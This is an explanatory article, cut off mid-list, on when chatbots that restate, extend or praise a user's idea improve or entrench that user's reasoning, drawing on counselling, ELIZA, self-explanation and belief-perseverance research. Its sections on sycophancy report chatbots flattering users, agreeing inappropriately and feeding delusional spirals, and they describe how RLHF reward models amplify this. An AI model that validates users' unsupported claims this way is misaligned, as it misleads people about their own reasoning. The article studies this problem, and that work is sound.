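# When a chatbot that reflects a user's ideas back improves their reasoning, and when it degrades it

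## What does it mean for a chatbot to reflect an idea back?

A chatbot reflects an idea back when its reply consists mainly of the idea the user has just given it. The reply may restate, summarise, develop or praise the idea. People commonly do this for one another, and counsellors learn it as a technique. Chatbots that run on large language models (programs that produce text by predicting what comes next) do it too, often without being asked.

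A person who sees their own reasoning laid out in a chatbot's reply may notice a gap in it and gain insight, meaning a change that makes their view more accurate, more complete or better connected. Or they may become more certain of the view, or more extreme in it, without any new evidence for it. Psychologists call this entrenchment, and it can feel much like insight to the person.

### Six kinds of reply

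Suppose a shop owner tells a chatbot that sales rose after the shop adopted a new logo, concludes that the logo caused the rise, and plans to spend the rest of the budget on branding. The message contains an observation, a causal inference and a plan that depends on the inference. The observation may well be right, but the inference is weak because the season, a price cut or a competitor's closure could have raised sales in the same weeks. The chatbot could answer in at least six ways.

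| Kind of reply | What it does | As an answer to the shop owner |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement | Says the idea again in other words, with no new content and no judgment | "Sales went up after the new logo, so you think the logo did it and want to put the remaining budget into branding." |
| Extension | Develops the idea in the direction it already points | "You could carry the new look over to your packaging and your shop window." |
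| Validation | Tells the user that the idea, the feeling or the person is right or good | "Great call. You clearly understand your customers." |
| Question back | Asks the user to supply something more | "What else changed in the weeks when sales went up?" |
| Selective reflection | Repeats part of the message and leaves out the rest | "So you're ready to put the rest of the budget into branding." |
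| Counterevidence | Brings in facts or arguments against the idea that the user did not supply | "Nearby shops that kept their old logos had the same rise last month." |

Restatement, extension, validation and selective reflection count as reflecting back because they all keep the owner's idea at the centre, while counterevidence does not. Some questions count and others don't. "What else changed?" prompts the owner to look for other causes. It is a small example of Socratic questioning, which leads someone to a conclusion through questions instead of stating it. "What do your customers like most about the logo?" assumes the owner's inference is correct, so it is closer to extension.

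Selective reflection is easy to overlook because everything in it comes from the user. The reply in the table drops the causal inference, so the owner would probably write next about how to spend the money. If the reply had repeated only the inference ("you think it was the logo"), the owner would more likely have given reasons for it. In *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, the philosopher Osler (2025) describes how a listener's questions similarly shape the stories people tell about themselves, by bringing some parts of an experience forward and pushing others into the background. Osler argues that chatbots now play this role too, but the argument is conceptual, and Osler does not measure how strongly they steer users.

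A chatbot can validate a user by shifting its stance toward the user's opinion or by paying compliments, and it can do either without the other. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026) tested these separately by having 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that did both, one or neither. Shifting toward the user's opinion made the chatbot seem less authentic and lowered trust when it also paid compliments, but raised both authenticity and trust when its tone was neutral. The experiment measured trust, not the quality of anyone's beliefs, but it suggests that people are better at noticing flattery than agreement. If a chatbot stopped saying "great call" but kept agreeing, users might be less likely to notice that it was validating them.

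Real replies often mix several kinds. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and used a language model to label what each message did. Reflective summaries appeared in 36.3% of the chatbots' messages, and claims that the user or the user's ideas had grand significance appeared in 37.5%. The researchers noticed that chatbots commonly rephrased the user's thought, extrapolated from it, and declared it unique and important, all at once. Because all 19 users had reported harm, the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary conversations, and the automated labels matched human judgments only moderately well. The researchers also class reflective summary by itself as a form of sycophancy. That seems too broad, since a bare restatement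 contains no judgment of the idea, but it is easier to understand in logs where summary and praise so often appeared together.

### From the counselling room to ELIZA

The deliberate use of restatement owes much to the American psychologist Carl Rogers, who developed "non-directive" therapy in the 1940s. In *Significant Aspects of Client-Centered Therapy*, Rogers (1946) held that counsellors best convey understanding through "sensitive reflection and clarification" of the client's attitudes. Their acceptance was to involve "neither approval nor disapproval", so a chatbot that opens with praise is not doing what he recommended. Rogers also told counsellors not to question, interpret, advise, persuade or reassure. Of the six kinds of reply, he therefore kept something close to restatement and excluded validation, questions and counterevidence.

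These rules were based on the belief that any evaluation puts people on their guard. A client who feels understood rather than assessed can drop that guard, explore attitudes more fully and become aware of some they had denied. The counsellor was also not supposed to just repeat the client's words. *Behind the Mirror* (Arnold, 2014) traces how Rogers revised the practice over several decades. In 1942 a reflection could use only what the client had already said and clarify only insights the client had already had. By 1949 Rogers was warning against reflections phrased as flat declarations, because these set the therapist up as the authority on what the client feels. Eventually a reflection became a tentative understanding that the therapist offers for the client to correct. This lets the client catch errors, at least when they know the answer.

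That condition matters when the method moves outside therapy. A client is usually the best authority on their own feelings, but the shop owner has no special knowledge of why sales changed. The owner can correct a chatbot that misdescribes their theory, but an accurate reflection of a mistaken theory leaves the mistake in place. Rogers expected more than this, and wrote that insight tends to help people face external reality, as well as themselves, more adequately. His evidence was clinical cases and some early research by colleagues. Experiments did not test whether being listened to changes what a speaker thinks until later.

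Joseph Weizenbaum brought Rogers's manner to computers with ELIZA, a program he wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explains the procedure in full. The program scanned a typed sentence for a keyword, split the sentence with a template attached to that keyword, and put one of the pieces into a stock phrase. One rule turned any sentence of the form "I am X" into "How long have you been X?", whatever X meant, so "I am sure the logo did it" becomes "How long have you been sure the logo did it?" If the program found no keyword, it could use a remark such as "Please go on". The published sample conversation seems to represent the program fairly, since *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) reports running the original code and reproducing that conversation almost exactly.

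The therapist's role suited the program because a psychiatrist can ask about ordinary things without seeming ignorant of them. In Weizenbaum's example, a psychiatrist who hears about a long boat ride says "Tell me about boats", and the patient assumes that the request has a purpose. The patient supplies the intelligence the program lacks, and so keeps a "sense of being heard and understood". (*ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that Weizenbaum meant the program as a platform for research on communication between people and machines, so his larger aim was probably not therapy or a parody of it.) Some people who used ELIZA were very hard to convince that it was not human. This is anecdotal, since Weizenbaum gives no count, but he took it seriously enough to warn that the "illusion of understanding" was easy to create and carried a danger. He thought the ability to draw valid conclusions from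 what one hears was a better test of understanding than the ability to keep a conversation going, which proved little.

ELIZA could not have passed that test, because it threw away nearly everything the user typed. Present-day chatbots, when asked directly, can list half a dozen reasons why a shop's sales might rise, so it is unclear why one would answer the shop owner with "Great call".

### Sycophancy and where it comes from

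Part of the answer is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them more than the evidence warrants. Agreement is often deserved, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement and judges each reply against the status of the user's claim, which may be valid, refuted, contested or merely unsupported. The shop owner's claim is unsupported. The logo may really have worked, but a chatbot that says it did is still being sycophantic because nothing in the message justifies that reply. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) formally analyzes only the simpler case in which the user is wrong.

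Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way of training chatbots that have already learned to produce text. Raters compare replies to the same message and choose the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score any reply, and training then makes the chatbot more likely to give replies that score highly. In the idealised version that Shapira and colleagues study, the new probability of a reply is proportional to its old probability multiplied by a weight, *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is the reply's score and *β* is how strongly training favours high scores. Agreement with mistaken users therefore becomes more common exactly when agreeing replies have a larger average weight than correcting ones. If a model agrees with a mistaken user half the time, and agreeing replies have twice the weight, it will agree two thirds of the time after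 training. If it had agreed only 2% of the time at the start, the same weights would raise that to about 4%, so the same bias increases agreement more when the model was unsure to begin with.

Raters might favour agreement because it feels supportive or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models learn this preference. They took factual questions to which a user had attached a wrong belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The correcting replies scored higher on average for most of the questions, but the agreeing replies scored higher for roughly 30 to 40% of them. When the researchers had a chatbot produce several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement scored higher and fell on the others.

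The human choices are similarly mixed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded replies in three large collections of human ratings on a seven-step scale that runs from strong challenge, through clarifying questions and neutral replies, to explicit validation. In the collection with the largest difference, people preferred the more validating reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less validating one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gaps in the other two were 8.6 and 1.5 points, and ties were the most common result in all three. Many of the positive gaps arose where the user was right and deserved agreement. But for mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points among the volunteers who vote on the open website Chatbot Arena, and slightly negative in a collection designed to capture diverse values across five countries.

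These results rule out the simplest explanation, that people like flattery and chatbots learn to supply it. A preference for flattery that is weak on average may still be strong for some kinds of message and some groups of raters. Human ratings are also not the only source of pressure, since developers train chatbots on the verdicts of automated judges too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that when a language model wrote a grading guide for "supportiveness", the guide rewarded replies that "validate their views". They trained a small model on similar guides, chosen because they seemed likely to cause problems, and it showed about 3 points more inappropriate agreement than when trained on guides with the opposite emphasis. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question had a larger effect, about 7 points on average across 14 models.

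### Telling better reasoning from worse

Whether any of this harms the shop owner depends on how it affects the owner's judgment, which researchers can measure in several ways. The most obvious is accuracy, the share of a person's judgments that are true. Measuring accuracy requires a known answer, so many experiments use puzzles or factual questions. The owner's causal claim may never get a known answer unless the shop tests it, for instance by using the old logo in one branch and the new one in another.

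Calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. Someone who is 90% sure of each of twenty judgments but gets only twelve right (60%) is overconfident by 30 percentage points. For moral and political questions without an agreed answer, researchers often measure attitude extremity instead, which is how far a person's opinion is from the midpoint of a scale. They can also test awareness of the other side by asking people to give the best reasons against their own view. Felt insight is the simplest to measure, since researchers only have to ask people how much better they now understand the matter.

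These measures need not move together. Suppose the owner was 60% sure the logo worked and is 90% sure after being told "Great call". The compliment contained no information about sales, so nothing justifies the change. Yet if the logo did work, the owner's belief is now closer to the truth. The harm is visible only across many owners, when their confidence has risen by 30 points but the share who are right hasn't changed.

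Good calibration is not enough either. A person who answers "50%" to every yes-or-no question is perfectly calibrated if half the answers are yes, but may know nothing about the subject. A more extreme opinion is sometimes justified, since an owner who runs the two-branch test and sees a clear difference should become more certain. A person's view can also become more complete without changing their decision, as when an owner learns that sales rise every spring but still bets on branding.

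The feeling of insight is probably the least reliable guide. Osler, drawing on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, notes that the pleasant "a-ha" moment that often accompanies understanding can also occur without it, and that it tends to make people more confident and stop inquiring. A fluent summary of the logo theory could plausibly give the shop owner that feeling, and she or he would then have less reason to check last year's sales figures. This is a problem for chatbot training as well as research, because raters choosing between two replies may respond more to how satisfying a reply felt than to whether it improved anyone's judgment.

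## How does explaining something improve a person's understanding of it?

People who explain new material to themselves as they study, working out reasons the material doesn't give, usually learn more than people who only read it. Psychologists call this the self-explanation effect. It is probably the best evidence that putting ideas into words can produce real insight, because researchers test what people can do afterwards rather than relying on how much people feel they have understood.

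### Chi's experiments

The psychologist Michelene Chi and her colleagues described the effect in a 1989 study of eight college students, who read part of a physics textbook and then studied three worked examples, which are problems printed with their solutions. Such examples tend to list steps without reasons, and the students could explain the steps aloud as much or as little as they liked. *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues, 1994) reports that when the students later solved problems themselves, the four more successful ones got 82% right and had given 15.3 explanations per example. The other four got 46% right and had given 2.8.

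This was only a correlation. Students who are already good at physics may simply find more to say about it. So in 1994 Chi's team asked only some students to explain what they read, and compared them with the rest. Twenty-four eighth-graders (aged about 13) read a 101-sentence passage on the human circulatory system, printed one sentence per sheet. Fourteen explained each sentence after reading it, and the other ten read the passage twice.

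LearnLab's *Prompted Self-explanation* reproduces the instructions, which were very open-ended. Students had to say what new information a line gave them, how it related to what they had already read, and whether it gave them a new insight or raised a question. The experimenter also asked them to clarify vague answers and, at 22 points, asked what a particular part of the system was for.

The scores of the students who explained rose by 32 percentage points, and those of the rereaders rose by 22. On the hardest questions, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points. One of these questions was why the pulmonary vein, which carries blood from the lungs to the heart, has no valve. The passage did not give the answer, so students had to reason that because the lungs are close to the heart, the heart can push blood through them with enough force that the blood is unlikely to flow backwards.

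Chi and colleagues also reconstructed each student's overall picture of the system. In the correct picture, blood makes two loops from the heart, one to the lungs and back and one to the body and back. Eight of the 14 explainers ended up with the most accurate version of this picture, compared with two of the nine rereaders who hadn't started with it. The four students who produced the most explanations (87 each on average) all reached it, but only one of the four whom the researchers classed as low explainers (29 each) did.

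The experiment was small, and the students who explained spent a little over two hours on the passage, while the others spent a little over one. The questions about what each part was for may also have directed the explainers to exactly what the hardest test questions required. Differences in ability are a less likely explanation, because the advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for scores on a standard achievement test, and explainers with higher and lower scores gained about the same amount.

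### How explaining can correct a mistaken idea

Chi and colleagues propose that explaining works partly because every text leaves things out. Their passage gave the function of only 11 of the 22 parts it described. For example, one sentence said that the septum divides the heart lengthwise into two sides, and another said that the right side pumps blood to the lungs and the left side to the rest of the body. One student explained that the septum is there "so that the blood doesn't get mixed up". The student had to infer this, because neither sentence states it.

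Students who explained a lot and students who explained little could equally well repeat the functions that the passage stated. But of the 11 functions it left out, the high explainers worked out 10.5 on average and the low explainers 7.8. About 41% of all the explanations connected the current sentence with earlier ones, and at least 30% drew on everyday knowledge, such as what a wall does. The physics students seem to have done something similar. In *The Content of Self-Explanations*, Chi and VanLehn traced those students' explanations to principles they had read about earlier and generalisations from the steps in front of them.

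Inferring what is missing also leads people to compare their old beliefs with new information. One boy began the biology experiment believing that blood travels from the lungs straight to the rest of the body. Then he read that blood carrying oxygen returns from the lungs to the left atrium, one of the heart's chambers. While explaining this sentence, he noticed that it conflicted with his belief and changed one step in the route he had imagined, concluding that the blood must go back to the heart and be pumped again before it reaches the body.

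About a quarter of the explanations in each of the physics and biology experiments were wrong. Chi and colleagues found no sign that the wrong explanations held students back, and suggest that they may even have helped. Once a student has stated a wrong idea, a later sentence can directly contradict it, and in this experiment the later sentences were always correct. This is an interpretation, since the researchers didn't separately test what happens after a wrong explanation.

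They also think it matters that students explained in small pieces. They give the example of a child whom another researcher, Scardamalia, asked how a cut heals. After reading about blood clots, the child said that platelets form a scab that protects the skin. When asked for his own theory, he said that the cut blood vessel dies and the heart stops sending blood to it until it heals. Both accounts were complete, and the child could recite the new one without giving up the old one. A narrower question, such as whether blood still flows to a cut, would have made the conflict easier to see.

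If Chi and colleagues are right about this, how a chatbot restates an idea could matter. "You think the new logo raised your sales" gives the shop owner a complete theory to agree with. Separating the claims ("sales rose in March; the new logo went up in March; you think one caused the other") makes each one easier to check. No experiment described here compared these two replies, so this is only a plausible extension of the theory.

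Self-explanation requires more than repeating an idea. Chi and colleagues did not count paraphrases as self-explanations, and they suspect that summarising teaches less than explaining because it doesn't require people to connect new material with what they already know. *Learning from explaining* (Rittle-Johnson, Saylor and Swygert, 2008) supports the distinction. In its experiment, 54 four- and five-year-olds solved classification problems and were told whether they were right. Each child then explained the correct solutions to their mother, explained them to themselves, or repeated them. Both groups that explained solved more problems correctly afterwards than the group that repeated. Those who explained to their mothers did best on new kinds of problem.

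### How large is the benefit?

Many researchers have since repeated the basic comparison. Bisra and colleagues (2018) combined 69 comparisons between learners who were prompted or instructed to explain and learners who were not. The average effect size was *g* = 0.55. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical learner in the explaining groups did better than about 71% of those in the other groups. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), a review for teachers, lists Bisra and colleagues' results for different prompts, tasks and comparison groups.

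Some prompts may work better than others. Asking learners to define or elaborate a concept had an average effect of 0.87, compared with 0.68 for asking them to explain part of the material and 0.42 for asking them to justify a decision. Asking them to explain how they had planned or performed the task had an effect of 0.19, which was not reliably different from zero, but only three comparisons tested it. Most of these gaps could be due to chance or to other differences between the experiments. The clearest contrast, between asking about concepts and asking about planning or performance, suggests that prompts should focus on the subject itself. For example, "how would a logo make someone buy more?" may be more useful than "how did you arrive at that view?"

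Producing one's own explanation seems to help more than receiving one from someone else, though a good ready-made explanation seems to provide a substantial part of the benefit. In Bisra's figures, the effect of explaining was 0.67 when the comparison group received nothing extra, and 0.35 when it received a ready-made explanation. This is evidence, though not decisive, that explaining does more than add information the textbook omitted, which a teacher could also supply.

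However, the figure of 0.35 comes from only six comparisons, and research on mathematics is less favourable. Rittle-Johnson, Loehr and Durkin (2017), in *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning*, describe several experiments in which students learned about as much from reading explanations as from producing them. The students often had trouble producing correct explanations, and Rittle-Johnson and colleagues think that more support might have changed the result. This suggests that learners who can explain something correctly learn at least as much by doing so as by being told, but it is uncertain whether explaining has any advantage for those who struggle to do it.

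Some of the benefit may come from the extra time that explaining takes, as in Chi's experiment. In Bisra's data the effect was 0.72 where the explaining group took longer and 0.41 where both groups took equally long. The difference was not statistically reliable, and only five comparisons had confirmed equal times, but 0.41 is probably a fairer estimate of the effect of explaining by itself. To separate explaining from extra time, McEldoon, Durkin and Rittle-Johnson (2012) taught 69 children in grades 2 to 4 to solve equations such as 3 + 4 + 8 = __ + 8. Some children explained answers, some solved the same number of problems without explaining, and some solved extra problems to fill the time that explaining would have taken. According to Rittle-Johnson and colleagues, the children who explained learned more than those who solved the same number of problems. Their advantage over the children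 with extra practice was smaller and appeared only on some parts of the test.

Some of the gains found in the mathematics research may also fade quickly. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues combined 26 published experiments and separated tests taken on the same day from those taken a week to a month later.

| What the test measured | Effect on the same day | Effect after a week to a month |
|---|---|---|
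| Carrying out a procedure | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Understanding a concept | 0.33 | −0.05 |
| Adapting a procedure to new problems | 0.46 | 0.32 |

On delayed tests, only the effect on adapting procedures was reliably above zero. Only nine of the experiments included a delayed test, which may be too few to detect a lasting effect on concepts. Seven experiments took place in classrooms, four of them with computer tutors, and their average effects (0.38 for procedures and 0.15 for concepts) could both be due to chance. In a laboratory, an experimenter is usually watching, which may make people try harder to explain than they would at home with a chatbot.

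Some experiments found that explaining did harm. This seems to be partly because a prompt to explain directs attention to one thing and away from others. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues describe prompts that led students to think about the principles behind a calculation. The students understood the principles better but became worse at the calculation. In a related experiment on tax law, students practised fewer calculations while they were explaining. Prompts can also be redundant. Asking children to explain their answers added nothing when they had already received a lesson on what the equals sign means.

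Research on worked examples, the kind of material Chi began with, poses a more direct challenge. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) combined 181 effect sizes from 55 studies and found that worked examples improved performance by 0.48 on average, but by less when they came with prompts to explain them. Bisra and colleagues, by contrast, compared people who studied with and without prompts, and found that prompts improved learning from worked examples by 0.36. The result from Barbieri and colleagues probably depends largely on comparing different studies, which may also have differed in their students, lessons or tests, so it is too early to conclude that prompts make worked examples less effective. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that asking for an explanation improves every lesson, especially one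 that already sets out each step clearly.

A recent experiment fits this more cautious picture. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave 92 people an hour of calculus practice. Some participants explained nothing, some chose explanations from a menu, and some wrote their own explanations and received feedback on them from a language model. All three groups improved, with no significant difference in their scores on the final test. On problems that didn't contain enough information to solve, people who had written explanations later gave better explanations than those who had explained nothing, by 11.9 percentage points. The results suggest that adding a chatbot to self-explanation won't automatically produce large gains. They don't show that such feedback is useless, because an hour is short and writing takes up time that the other groups could spend on more problems.

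### Explaining a correct answer and explaining one's own

In nearly all of this research, people explained material that was correct. Robert Siegler tested how much this matters in an experiment published in 1995, using a number conservation task. In a typical version, an adult lays out two rows with the same number of objects and then spreads one row out. Many five-year-olds then say the longer row has more. To answer correctly, they must understand that moving the objects doesn't change how many there are.

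Siegler chose five-year-olds who had failed a test of this kind and gave them four training sessions. All the children learned whether their answers were right, and one group received only this feedback. A second group also explained the reasoning behind their answers before hearing whether they were right. The third group gave an answer, learned the experimenter's correct answer, and then explained how the experimenter had arrived at it.

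The children who explained the experimenter's answers learned considerably more than the others, getting 62% correct across the sessions. Those who explained their own answers got 48%, and those who explained nothing got 49%. These percentages come from Isegoria's *Being asked to explain the experimenter’s reasoning produced considerably more learning* (2021), a blog post that quotes another website's summary. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues also say that explaining correct answers helped substantially, while explaining one's own was no better than not explaining.

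Learning what the adult wanted to hear probably doesn't fully explain the successful children's improvement, because all three groups found out which answers the adult considered right. A more serious problem is that the two explaining groups differed in when they explained as well as in whose answer they explained. The children who explained their own answers didn't yet know whether they were right, and might have learned more by explaining after the feedback. Either way, a child who thinks the longer row has more will probably point to its length when asked why. A child asked why the adult thinks the rows are equal must look for another reason, and may notice that nobody added or removed anything.

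Other experiments support the same conclusion. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues found three studies, two of them Siegler's, that compared explaining correct information with explaining one's own reasoning before feedback. In all three, people who explained correct information became better at solving the problems. They therefore recommend asking learners to explain material known to be correct.

Explaining wrong answers can also help. In a later study by Siegler, children who explained why right answers were right and why wrong answers were wrong did better on new kinds of problem than children who explained only the right ones. Algebra students have also understood concepts better after explaining incorrect examples. But Barbieri and colleagues found larger benefits from correct examples alone than from incorrect ones or a mixture, so it is unclear how often wrong examples are worth including.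 Where they did help, the learners knew that the examples were wrong.

A person talking to a chatbot that reflects ideas back is usually explaining their own idea, and they may not know whether it is right. Suppose the chatbot restates the shop owner's theory and asks why the logo worked. The owner can easily answer that it looks modern, stands out from across the street and suits younger customers. Producing these reasons requires inference, as it did for the student who worked out what the septum is for, but they all assume that the logo worked. If the chatbot then develops each reason, the owner may never see anything that would correct a mistaken theory, as the textbook sentence corrected the boy's picture of the heart. The owner is worse off than even the children in Siegler's experiment who explained their own answers, because those children found out afterwards whether they were right.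 Explaining a view can also make a person more attached to it.

When a chatbot extends a user's idea, the chatbot produces the new inferences and the user only reads them. Chi and colleagues cite Webb's review of 19 studies of small-group learning, in which students who gave detailed explanations tended to achieve more, but receiving them had few significant links with achievement. These are correlations, and able students may simply explain more. But together with the experiments on self-explanation, they suggest that a user could read a fluent extension of their own idea and miss much of the benefit of thinking it through.

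The owner has correct material to work with, such as last year's sales figures or the memory of a price cut. The chatbot could bring it into the conversation by asking, "What else changed in the weeks when sales went up?" The owner would then have to reconcile it with the theory. If the owner has no such material, a question alone can't supply it. The chatbot could instead report that nearby shops with old logos had the same rise in sales, if it had good evidence for this, and ask the owner what might explain it. That would be closer to what Siegler asked of his most successful group, because the owner would be trying to explain a fact instead of defending a guess.

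## When does explaining one's own view make it harder to change?

The students who learned most from explaining had a correct textbook or answer in front of them. Explaining a false or only partly true claim, or one's own opinion, can make a belief harder to give up. Psychologists have described several ways this can happen, and the evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

### Looking for patterns and missing exceptions

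People usually explain a case by connecting it to something more general. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) reasoned in *The Hazards of Explanation* that asking people to explain should therefore make them look for broad patterns, even where the patterns don't fully hold.

In one experiment, 240 people had to learn to sort ten imaginary vehicles into two kinds, "Dax" and "Kez". Each description included a colour that no other vehicle had, a feature that suggested a warm or a cold climate (such as heavy insulation), and three irrelevant details. After each guess, the learners saw the right answer. Some then explained why the vehicle might be of that kind, while the others said aloud whatever they were thinking. Anyone could sort the vehicles perfectly by memorising the colours. For half the learners, sorting by climate also worked for every vehicle, but for the other half it was wrong for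 two of the ten in every round.

When the climate pattern had exceptions, 52% of the people who explained failed to sort all ten vehicles correctly within 15 rounds, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. When the pattern was reliable, the explainers learned slightly faster, though this could be due to chance. The explainers remembered the climate features better than the others did and the colours worse, so inattention doesn't account for their failures.

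In the second experiment, 164 people tried to learn which of ten individuals often gave to charity. Age and personality predicted the answer, though in some versions each had two exceptions. All the participants expected to have to explain the individuals' behaviour, but only some did so while learning. When there were exceptions, those who explained while learning made more errors than those who didn't. They were still getting the exceptions wrong more often in the fifth and last round, after seeing the right answers four times.

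These tasks are artificial. Williams and colleagues also point out that ignoring exceptions is sometimes sensible, since a rule that works for eight cases in ten may be worth keeping. But they suggest that explaining a single unrepresentative observation could produce the kind of belief that underlies a stereotype. The shop owner from the earlier examples has only one observation, a rise in sales after a new logo. If asked to explain it, the owner will probably come up with a general rule about branding, and may then treat a later month of poor sales as a fluke.

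### Believing an explanation after the evidence has gone

Suppose the owner then learns that the sales figures were wrong and sales never rose. The owner should stop believing in the logo, but Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) found in *Perseverance of Social Theories* that people often keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was false.

Researchers gave Stanford students descriptions of two firefighters, one successful and one not, along with each man's answers to a test of whether he preferred risky or cautious choices. Half the students read a version in which the successful firefighter took more risks, and the other half read one in which he was more cautious. The researchers then told the students that the cases were fictitious and that other students had received cases showing the opposite. Finally, the students gave their own opinion of how risk-taking and success were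 really related.

In the second of two experiments, only some of the 60 students wrote an explanation of the relationship before learning that the cases were fictitious. For one measure, the students predicted what percentage of successful and unsuccessful firefighters' choices would be risky on five new test questions. The table gives the difference between the two predictions, so a positive number means the students expected successful firefighters to take more risks.

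| What the students did | Read that risk-takers succeed | Read that cautious people succeed | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not explain, and never learned that the cases were invented | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Explained, then learned that the cases were invented | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
| Did not explain, and learned that the cases were invented | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

If the correction had worked completely, the gap would have closed, because only chance decided which cases a student read. The gap shrank by more than half among the students who hadn't explained, but by only about a sixth among those who had. Each cell of the table had only ten students, and on a more direct question about the test, the effect of explaining was smaller and could be due to chance. The effect was reliable when Anderson and colleagues combined all three measures.

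The students apparently understood and believed the correction. They described it accurately in discussions afterwards, but felt it had little to do with what they personally believed. Anderson and colleagues think this is because an explanation can remain convincing without the evidence that prompted it. A student might reason that a firefighter must take risks to save people from a burning building, and this sounds just as plausible after the two cases turn out to be fictitious. Keeping such a belief isn't necessarily irrational, since a bad example can draw attention to a real cause. But the students found opposite relationships equally easy to explain, so the ease of finding an explanation was a poor guide to whether it was true.

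In the first experiment, some students misunderstood the task and only restated how the two cases illustrated the relationship. After the correction, they held on to their beliefs less than students who had offered a general cause. The second experiment showed the same tendency, but too weakly to be reliable by itself, and students who already found the theory convincing may have been the ones who thought of causes. Still, the results suggest that a chatbot that restates the owner's observation entrenches the belief less than one that asks why logos work.

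Who produces the explanation may also matter. In *Belief Persistence after Evidential Discrediting* (1997), people who generated their own explanations for an outcome kept believing in it more, after the evidence was discredited, than people who read explanations written for them. The two groups did not show this difference when nothing was discredited. The effort of generating an explanation, which helps people learn, seems here to have made a mistaken belief last longer. A chatbot that asks users for the reasons behind their theory may therefore make the theory harder to correct than one that supplies all the reasons. However, these experiments did not involve chatbots, and users may come to regard a chatbot's reasons as their own.

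### Repeating an opinion

People's views may become more extreme even without being explained. In the 1970s, the psychologist Abraham Tesser found that people who spend longer thinking about something tend to evaluate it more extremely. He proposed that their impressions become more consistent as they think. For example, someone who likes a plan might dwell on its advantages and gradually pay less attention to its drawbacks.

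Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992), in *Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Extremity*, suspected that people silently repeat their opinion while they think, and that this repetition affects the opinion. In their first experiment, 150 students answered questions about issues such as nuclear power and the minimum wage. Each issue came up one, three or five times before the students rated their support for it on a 29-point scale. When the earlier questions offered only two answers, such as "good" or "bad", more repetition led to more extreme final ratings. When they used a nine-point scale, repetition had no visible effect, perhaps because students remembered roughly where they had placed themselves before. The difference between these two results was only marginally reliable. A second experiment found that opinions also became more extreme when students repeated them aloud in their own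 words, which is closer to what happens in conversation.

It is unclear how much of this is a change of opinion. Norris (2011), in *Real or Artifact*, considers whether people interpret the rating scale differently after repetition, and choose a number near the end because they feel more confident, not because they like or dislike the thing more. This would be a serious problem for a study of attitude extremity, but it would matter less to the shop owner, because becoming more confident through repetition alone is also a form of entrenchment.

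### What happens when others repeat the opinion back

The closest human parallel to a chatbot that reflects ideas back comes from research on group polarisation, the tendency of people who already agree to become more extreme after talking to one another. Psychologists had usually explained this by what group members hear, either new arguments for their side or signs that others share their opinion more strongly than they had thought. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995), in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, asked whether what members say also contributes.

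In an ordinary discussion, it is hard to separate the effect of explaining a view from the effect of hearing others discuss the issue, because people hear most about the topics they talk about most. So Brauer and colleagues put 140 students into groups of four who agreed about five political issues, and had them meet in pairs 15 times. At each meeting, one student spoke for 30 seconds on an assigned issue while the other listened, and then they swapped. The schedule made the number of times a student spoke about an issue (from zero to six) almost unrelated to the number of times they heard about it.

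Afterwards the students rated their attitudes on a scale where the most extreme answers were 14 points from the middle. Ratings were about 0.09 points more extreme for each additional time a student had spoken about an issue, a small effect that adds up to roughly half a point for someone who spoke six times. Hearing about an issue more often made no reliable difference, though hearing about it from more people probably did, by 0.21 points per person.

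The effect of speaking varied a great deal between groups. To find out why, the researchers transcribed discussions from 16 groups in which it had been especially strong or weak. The effect was stronger in groups whose members repeated one another's arguments more often (a correlation of 0.62). The correlation with how often speakers repeated their own arguments was weaker, at 0.35, and could be due to chance. Better arguments might be both more persuasive and more likely to be repeated, but the link with repetition by others remained after the researchers took ratings of argument quality into account. They hadn't predicted this result and had picked groups from the two extremes, so they ran a second experiment to test it.

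This time, groups of three students who broadly agreed talked freely for 16 minutes. In half the groups, one member had secret instructions to repeat or paraphrase the others' arguments as much as possible, with suggested phrases such as "I think Stephanie made a really good point". In the other groups, one member had to avoid using the others' arguments or making even short remarks like "I agree!", and the other two were also asked not to repeat each other. In a sample of ten groups, members used one another's arguments 11 times on average when one member was told to repeat them, and 6 times when members were told not to.

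In groups with a member who repeated the others' arguments, each additional time a student spoke about an issue was associated with a rating 0.44 points more extreme. In the other groups, the figure was 0.14 points, which was not reliably different from zero.

The difference in these figures between the two kinds of group was only marginally reliable (*p* < .10). It became statistically significant only after the researchers left out one unusual group, whose members said at least 30 times that they didn't know anything about an issue. More importantly, opinions became more extreme overall in both kinds of group, and not reliably more so where someone was repeating arguments. The repetition seems to have strengthened the link between speaking and becoming more extreme, without clearly making whole groups more extreme. And because students partly chose how often to speak, those who were becoming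 more convinced may have spoken more.

Brauer and colleagues offer three possible reasons why hearing one's argument from someone else would have this effect:

- The argument becomes more vivid and easier to remember.
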